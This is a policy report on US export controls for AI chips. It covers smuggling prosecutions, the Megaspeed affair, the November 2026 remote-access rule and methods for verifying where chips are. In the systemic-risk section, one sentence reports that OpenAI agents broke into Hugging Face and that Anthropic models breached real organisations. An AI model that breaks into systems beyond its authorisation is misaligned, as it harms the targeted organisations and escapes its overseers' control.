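In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling after trying to send Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China and Hong Kong with false shipping documents. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the prosecutor called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The $160 million in the title covers everything Hsu bought or tried to buy between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors believe that chips worth about $50 million reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. An estimate of the chips reaching China would therefore count this case at about three times its size if it used the $160 million figure.

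The Super Micro case is more than ten times larger, and most of it is unproven. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion worth of servers and pose as their final user, and that brokers then sent most of the servers to China. The indictment gives a value only for the servers allegedly diverted during a few weeks in April and May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million.

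The indictment also alleges that the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later Commerce Department officials, who came to check the servers. If this is true, inspectors can be fooled even when they get into the right building, unless they switch the machines on or test them in some other way.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea makes the core of the indictment much more credible, but it does not establish the guilt of the other defendants. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while Chang was still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. That article also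 names Alibaba as the recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the company says it knew nothing of the scheme.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia within two years. It grew out of a unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

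Shilov, citing the New York Times, reports that Megaspeed committed in 2024 to spend $2 billion on purchases over the following year. C4ADS puts the company's total imports of Nvidia hardware up to 2025 at $4.6 billion. The figures cover different periods, so both may be right.

American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The main public evidence is Bloomberg's report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or with another owner. Epoch AI used these figures in its model and allowed for the possibility that none of the missing processors had been diverted.

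Megaspeed's rental business and ownership raise two other issues that are easy to confuse with smuggling. The company rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, which US rules generally allowed at the time. Its ownership could be a more serious problem, because the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad would apply if its ultimate parent were Chinese. C4ADS describes a complex ownership structure, with owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had such ties, and Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls.

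The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, the executive who had led the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so other suppliers could still sell to it.

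The departments disagreed about this for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). Bessent had an interest in blaming Commerce, but Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had pressed for the listing, gave a similar account. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the month of the trade truce with China.

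Jensen Huang's 11-day resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, which began on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with Alice Huang, led to changes in policy. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on renting chips through foreign data centres, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported. Democrats in Congress have begun to investigate whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

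Commerce said it listed the companies because of the risk that they could be involved in diversion, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The listing is therefore not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. A week earlier, Commerce and Justice were still referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The delay matters more for judging the oversight system. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed about a month after officials asked for the records, but the government took another 17 months to list the companies.

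### The Bureau's staff and budget

Diverted chips are difficult to find because most are made outside the United States and may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from companies, voluntary self-disclosures and visits to buyers. In a speech on enforcement, a BIS official said that the agency could not monitor every export or investigate every possible violation, and that opening one case meant not pursuing another.

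The Bureau's budget for fiscal 2024 was about $191 million, which had to cover every product it controls, from machine tools to night-vision equipment. The Trump administration asked for roughly $303 million for 2026, and Congress provided about $235 million. The servers in the Super Micro indictment alone were worth more than ten times what Congress provided. In 2023 the Bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. More money will help, but new agents need time to learn the job, and a larger staff would not have resolved the disagreement over Megaspeed.

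The Bureau also needs a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a warehouse. Axelrod (2023), then the Bureau's head of enforcement, described a policy that gives that government 60 days to make a check possible. After that, the Bureau can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork, and continued delay can lead to the Entity List. These penalties give governments a reason to cooperate, but a buyer could easily move a few hundred servers within 60 days.

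### What transit states have done

Malaysia has taken the broadest steps. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin, tranship them or carry them through its territory. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

Officials could then compare a company's chip imports with its power use. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the rate for Amazon's H100 cluster, a company that had imported 50,000 chips and sent them elsewhere would use roughly 60 megawatts less than its import records implied. The comparison would not work for chips that an owner claimed to be storing. Malaysia has only announced the plan.

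In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they deceived server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The case involved servers worth $390 million. Fraud charges let Singapore prosecute such cases without enforcing American export controls, but it has to prove deception. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese investigators have searched Super Micro's offices and the homes of six people, and that prosecutors indicted nine more people over smuggled Nvidia B300 chips. Super Micro denies that there was a raid and says it gave investigators access voluntarily. In the Gulf, the main step has been the United Arab Emirates' promise to prevent diversion, made in its 2025 agreement with the United States.

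Transit states earn money from data centres and trade with both the United States and China, so their governments are ambivalent about enforcing American export controls. The November 2026 rule gives them a stronger incentive to do so. According to Mint, the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require more licences or downgrade their status under the controls. This threat may lead to more prosecutions, but it could also make governments less willing to share information that shows how many smuggled chips have already passed through their ports.

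### Did the controls limit China's computing power?

The export controls almost certainly left Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips than they would otherwise have bought. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, over four times the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. Buyers may have inflated their orders because they expected to get only part of them, but even half that number would be about twice the estimated smuggled supply.

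Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch AI notes that buyers in China may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one case a reseller charged about $103 million for servers worth roughly $50 million. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled hardware, so large clusters may be harder to keep running. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that developers still strongly preferred Nvidia's when they could get them. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term.

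The overall gap is large. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are about a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world. But the controls explain only part of the gap. American technology companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do, and probably would have even without the controls. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200, so some of the shortage should be attributed to China's own policy. Isolating the effect of the controls would require knowing how much Chinese companies would have bought in a free market, and the H200 orders are only a rough guide to that.

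Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than one might expect from the gap in computing power. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A month earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that the best open models, many of which are Chinese, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

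The actual lag, about seven months, was surprisingly short. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of a rival's computing power would need roughly 22 months to match the rival's result. Even at the fastest rate they considered plausible, a halving every five months, it would need about 14.

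The lag between Chinese and American models is short partly because a country's total number of chips matters less than how many its best developers can use in a single training run, and China can concentrate its chips in a few companies. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, study published research and train their models on the answers of American ones. A chip shortage may do the most harm by limiting how many users a company can serve, which benchmarks don't measure. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls, so it doesn't prove that they failed, but it is evidence against the claim that they have kept China far behind.

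### Did they reduce systemic risk?

The evidence on this is much thinner, because researchers have mostly counted chips and compared benchmark scores, and neither measures danger directly. The best argument that the controls helped is that they slowed the spread of the most capable models. If a Chinese company publishes an open model with a dangerous ability seven months after an American company first develops it, defenders have seven months to prepare. The controls may have contributed some of that time, though nobody can say how much. The benefit also depends on American developers using that time to strengthen defences, which no export control requires them to do.

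The controls have had no comparable effect on developers in the United States. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic models that breached real organisations came from companies with ample access to chips. If the controls lengthen the American lead, laboratories could use the extra time for testing or for building more capable systems, depending on how cautious they are.

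Smuggling also makes some computing power harder to oversee, because a lawful sale comes with an invoice, a named customer and often a service contract, while the owner of a smuggled chip has good reasons to hide it. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate would be enough for 13 clusters of 50,000 H100s, each large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. But many of these chips went to separate buyers in orders of a few hundred, too few for a run of that size in any reasonable time. The larger consignments are more worrying, and they would have to be found before anyone could rely on a count of China's chips under an international agreement to limit training runs.

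## Renting chips from abroad and the rule of November 2026

By ChinaTalk's median estimates, Chinese companies get more computing power from chips they rent abroad than from any other source. Until November 2026, most people in the industry thought this was legal.

### Why a rental was not an export

US export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these. The customer logs in over a network, uploads its program and data, and downloads the results, such as the weights of a model it has trained. The chips stay in the data centre and still belong to its owner.

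The Bureau of Industry and Security took this view in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The Bureau similarly held that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the foreigner could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

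Renting chips instead of owning them makes very little difference to an AI company, because it can train the same model in a month on 10,000 rented H100s as on 10,000 of its own.

The October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for data centres abroad, and many of them rented instead. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because of data centres built to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (2026) describes how Chinese firms made do with older Nvidia chips and domestic ones, and used data centres in places like Southeast Asia when they needed the best hardware.

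### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check who their foreign customers were. The proposal relied on emergency powers against foreign hackers rather than on export law, so the department did not need to decide whether renting out chips counted as an export. Cloud companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

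The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty, and there has been no sign of a final version since. The proposal would have covered customers from every foreign country and given officials some information about the models those customers were training. But it would have applied only to American cloud companies and their resellers, so a Malaysian company renting out its own chips would not have had to check its customers.

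A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would change export law to let the government control foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technologies through cloud services, as it already controls shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by November. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau had lobbied for it, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

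In May 2025, as it abandoned the AI Diffusion rule, the Bureau warned suppliers to look out for cloud companies that trained models for Chinese firms. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the Bureau considered such training a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model that might support those uses. An ordinary commercial rental, such as one to a Chinese online retailer, did not raise this problem.

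Guidance of 31 May 2026 reminded exporters that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips under the 2023 rule, which was still in force. A Chinese company's Singapore branch therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but on the usual reading it could still rent them from an unrelated owner.

### What the new section requires

BIS (2026) announced its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 15 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments. It took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

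The main addition to the export regulations, section 744.24, requires a licence to send AI chips, or servers that contain them, to certain foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or is about to provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips concerned.

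The rule covers chips for data centres in any country outside the United States. Chips for a site in Norway, for example, need a licence if the site rents enough computing to a Chinese company. Some press reports misdescribed the rule. It took effect within the week, but Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* gave a starting date 90 days away. A separate requirement for five countries depends on where the chips are going, but the article described it as applying to companies with headquarters in those countries.

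Country Group D:5 has 22 members. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Cambodia, Haiti and Nicaragua among them. Few companies from those countries rent hundreds of AI chips, so in practice the rule mostly affects China.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the Bureau will review rental applications case by case rather than ban the rentals. A Chinese company that wants to buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian data centre owner that wants to rent the same company a minority share of the centre does not.

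An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings, because the Bureau counts "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system, even if the only link between them is digital.

On paper, the rule also covers renting through a middleman. It applies to computing provided "to or for" a listed company, and the Bureau reads "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, this includes renting to a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a listed company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Read literally, the rule could cover a Japanese software firm that rents chips in Osaka and sells its model to a company in Shanghai.

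The most unusual provision covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the limit to Chinese customers, the Bureau treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, although the chips have not moved. Whoever holds or is responsible for the hardware must get the licence, even if they had no part in importing it. WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer about the licence requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Owners also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content.

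### What the limit would allow a customer to train

The Bureau did not say how many chips the limit represents. National Law Review worked it out from manufacturers' specifications.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

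Four racks of current Nvidia hardware are therefore enough to require a licence. The limit is less than half the amount the AI Diffusion rule would have let a single buyer import each year as a small order.

It can also be converted into training time. Dividing by 16 gives the speed for 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

If the chips average 40 percent of peak, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would then take

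10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days.

A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, would take more than ten years. Using 8-bit numbers would halve both times.

No company would train a leading model on so little hardware, because its competitors would have released better models long before it finished. The Bureau could have set the limit much higher if it had wanted only to keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. Finishing such a run in six months takes about 16,000 H100s, or 21 times the limit.

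The low figure makes more sense as a way to hold back China's AI industry as a whole. A few hundred H100s can serve many users, run experiments, or further train an existing model, and requiring a licence for each use will make it slower and more expensive. BIS's stated aim of stopping companies from getting round existing controls supports this reading. So does the rule's trigger, which is the customer's nationality, regardless of how carefully the customer tests its models.

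Systemic risk is still an argument for a low limit, because small clusters can train increasingly capable models and customers may get better at combining clusters. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster at the limit could perform in about four months. But this example also weakens the case for the rule as a safety measure, since a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to train such a model without a licence.

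### Questions about the customer's customers

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that they lacked this knowledge under the rule, sellers must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

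A server maker in Taiwan therefore has to know who rents from a data centre in Johor, and who owns the renter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators a right to this information. Holland & Knight notes that the duty to ask about control as well as ownership seems to expand the idea of an ultimate parent, and with it the range of covered customers.

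These are the most demanding customer checks that the United States has so far attached to AI chips. The 2024 proposal would have had cloud companies report large training runs to the government, whereas under these checks private companies mostly keep the records and must be able to hand them over. The checks depend on honest answers. A front company with a Singaporean director and a false list of shareholders could pass many of them, and the Bureau has few agents to visit such companies.

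### The 90-day deadline and the exemption for recommendations

Data centres that provided "significant" computing power to these companies before the rule was published must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to continue. Those without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that has to buy new chips every few years.

The clause is hard to apply. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 limit, and did not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. An operator with an eligible contract can presumably continue while it applies for a licence, but one that has misjudged its eligibility may already be breaking the law.

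Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These are programs that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app. To qualify, a system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose and must not generate new content. Anyone who relies on the exemption must file a report with the Bureau.

The exemption should help Chinese-owned shopping and video apps with many users abroad, and the work it allows has little to do with the main worries about advanced AI. But compliance is hard to check, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Methods for telling the two uses apart from outside are immature, so officials will usually have only the report to rely on.

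### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the eventual customer is. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Officials will decide on licence applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it cooperates with the Bureau.

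Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the supplier reports each month what it sent them. The reports must list the product, TPP, quantity and date of each transaction, the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users. Together with the licence applications from everyone else, they should give Washington a fairly complete record of new lawful shipments to these countries, though not of the chips that were already there. This record is a partial, national version of the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed.

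The exemption also favours American cloud companies over local ones. A Malaysian operator must wait for a licence to expand, while an American competitor nearby can take delivery at once. Both still need a licence under section 744.24 if they rent more than the limit to Chinese companies. President Trump has separately suggested restrictions on data centres that American companies run abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer could not tell what policy might follow.

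The rule also tightens controls on Chinese-designed chips made in foreign factories, which would otherwise be another way around the limits on buying and renting. Factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted AI chip if its designer is from one of the five countries or from a more tightly controlled country. According to Holland & Knight, designers from Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" either, and face immediate disruption unless the Bureau has already approved them.

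### Does the Bureau have authority over a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over items. WilmerHale argues that the Bureau now appears to claim power over a service as well, even when foreigners provide it. The firm finds it unclear whether the law supports every part of the rule. The Bureau's earlier opinions weaken that claim, as does its support for the Remote Access Security Act, since it would have had less reason to ask Congress for a power it already had.

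The Bureau has a reasonable reply. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods, and the 2022 chip rule already required a licence for weaker chips that were going into a Chinese supercomputer. Section 744.24 likewise requires the seller to get a licence for the shipment, and the rental is only the reason for requiring it. The 2018 act also defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country, which supports the provision on later changes of use. The rule's text describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Agencies also often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

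The Bureau's authority is therefore probably strongest over new shipments. It looks weakest under the 90-day clause, where an owner may have bought every chip lawfully and changed nothing since, including its customers. A court may not rule on this soon, because the 2018 act exempts most of the Bureau's decisions from the usual challenges to agency rules.

Congress could settle the matter sooner. If the AI Overwatch Act's provisions on renting chips abroad remain in the final defence bill, they could give at least part of the policy a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to drop.

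### Were the old rentals already illegal?

The Bureau also claims that some rentals had been unlawful for three years. The 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau argues that this requirement always covered both chips that such a company would receive and chips for a data centre where it was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the total computing power. The Bureau advises anyone who violated the requirement to report themselves.

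National Law Review expects this to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, and Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The phrase "for an entity" can mean what the Bureau says it means, especially if an owner bought chips specifically to fulfil a contract with one Chinese customer. But the Bureau had never withdrawn its opinion that computing services were outside the regulations, and in the 2023 rule it asked the public how to deal with rented computing. Its May 2025 warning called training for Chinese firms a red flag, which would have been a strange description of something already forbidden. A company that relied on those statements has a good argument that it lacked fair notice.

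Earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, evidently to satisfy the half-share test. Following that advice is no longer enough, because an operator with 10,000 H100s could do so and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the new limit.

The two tests also cover different cases. A small data centre with 600 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese company is below the new limit, but its supplier would have needed a licence under the Bureau's reading of the 2023 rule.

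### Effects in China and the host countries

If the Bureau refused most licences, Chinese companies could lose much of their computing power, since rented chips made up about 37 percent of the total in ChinaTalk's estimate. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule would make advanced chips more expensive for Chinese AI firms and slow their innovation, but would be "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who would have the domestic market to themselves.

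How much those chipmakers gain depends on how many chips they can produce. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, said that the chipmakers had not kept up with demand and that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia, though he thought supply could improve from 2027. Until then, the rule is more likely to leave Chinese companies short of computing than to move them quickly to Huawei. Beijing may accept some shortage. Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University noted that its current five-year plan emphasises homegrown technology.

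The United States could also use the rule as leverage in talks with China, as it did with the H20 restrictions in 2025. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen the week the rule came out, and were expected to discuss AI and export controls. The Bureau can change an interim rule after the comment period, or approve licences generously without changing it.

Nvidia has warned of lost business, but its losses will depend on whether data centres can replace their Chinese customers. Many probably can where demand for AI computing exceeds supply. The five countries have more at stake, because their operators built some of these sites with Chinese customers in mind and now need Washington's permission to expand. Malaysia had announced its own disclosure plan for data centres the week before the rule came out. That plan could now help its companies get licences, since US officials will consider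 how well a country enforces its controls.

### Computing that the rule does not cover

The rule's largest omission is computing rented inside the United States. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, and an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. As National Law Review points out, the rule's text therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing in Virginia. An American cloud company would know that customer's billing details, and American officials can question the company far more easily than they could an operator in Malaysia. But the rule does not require the company to report the customer, whereas the abandoned 2024 proposal might have required a report for a large training run.

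A Chinese company can also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Ten such contracts would give it about 7,500 H100s, which it could use for separate jobs such as answering users' requests. It is less clear whether the sites would count as linked if the customer connected them itself for a single training run. Replacing the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad would take roughly 1,350 contracts of this size, so the gap is more useful to individual firms than to the industry.

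Section 744.24 places no limit on customers from unlisted countries unless they are working for a listed company or supplying one with models. A developer from Canada or India could rent 50,000 H100s in Norway and complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The chip seller would have to find out who owned the developer, but nobody would have to ask what it was training or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

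## Checking where chips are: location verification and the Chip Security Act

Several US rules now depend on where a chip is. The rule of November 2026 treats a server bound for Norway differently from the same server bound for Malaysia, and does not cover one that stays in Virginia. But once the seller has shipped a chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security usually has only paperwork and occasional visits to check where it is. Congress is close to requiring a better way to check the location of exported AI chips, but would leave the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department.

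### Inspections, returned chips and company statements

The most direct method is to send inspectors to the data centre to pick a random sample of chips and compare the serial numbers with their records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which compares methods that the United States could introduce within about a year, rates visits as highly effective but too expensive for anything except risky exports. Inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be there, but the Bureau's licence files and export filings show what companies have shipped over time, not what is on the racks today.

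The sample can be small. If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, 22 serial numbers drawn at random will include at least one missing chip about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). If more than a third are missing, as Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed suggested, ten serial numbers give a 99 percent chance of including one. This assumes that the owner can't produce a convincing substitute, like the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say that one defendant in that case also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them and to confirm that the machines work.

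Video is a cheaper way to check where chips are. The owner can install fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, or an employee can walk through the building with a camera while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions. AI-generated video has made both methods harder to trust than they were a few years ago.

The Bureau could also ask an owner to ship a randomly chosen chip within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check it and return it. Removing a few more chips would not be much of a burden, because data centres already replace chips that fail. Among 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 percent were replaced each year because of hardware failures. The embassies and consulates would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

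The cheapest method is company attestation, a signed statement that the chips are where they should be. The statement is reliable only if the signer is honest and has actually checked. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checks of the invoices and shipping papers behind such statements. People can forge these documents, and chips often pass from a few large distributors to many small resellers. The original seller is generally liable for a reseller's actions only if it knew the chips would be diverted. If a signed statement turns out to be false, prosecutors can use it as evidence, as Singapore's fraud cases show.

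American authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This works for shipments already under suspicion, but not for tracking every exported chip for years.

### How signal delay limits the distance

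Locating a chip by signal delay, often called ping-based verification, works because no message can travel faster than light. It needs a trusted "landmark" server at a known place and a chip with its own secret key.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
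3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered and that it did so after receiving the challenge.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip may be there, in much of peninsular Malaysia or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. It can't be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 750 km.

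The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated distance, so even a chip next door to the server can have a high limit. A slow reply therefore proves very little about where a chip is, although a fast one is good evidence that it is nearby. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

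*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a statistical alternative. Each server uses its past measurements to estimate how likely a given delay is at each distance, and the system picks the location that best fits all the replies. Internet providers' records of network layout could serve as a further check. The statistical method gives a better estimate than the circles do, but it loses the physical guarantee because it relies on networks behaving as they did before.

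The precision needed depends on how close the nearest border is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes signal delay as relatively imprecise. It is still precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule China out, and would probably need other nearby servers to confirm the result.

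There is little public evidence of how accurate location verification is on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, but they don't give its error in kilometres. Nvidia's software gives a rough idea of where a chip is operating, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which draws on Reuters.

### What silence means

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. The method therefore can't locate chips while they are on a ship or in a warehouse, which is when much diversion happens. It also can't settle a dispute like the one over Megaspeed if the missing chips are supposedly in storage.

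A chip that stops responding to location checks may have broken, been switched off, lost its network connection or been smuggled to China. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, about 4,500 of every million exported chips would fail permanently in a year. The Bureau could not investigate each one, but it could look for patterns. Failures should be scattered across many sites, whereas smuggled chips would tend to disappear from one buyer's account by the hundred. A loss on the scale that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would be hard to mistake for ordinary hardware failure.

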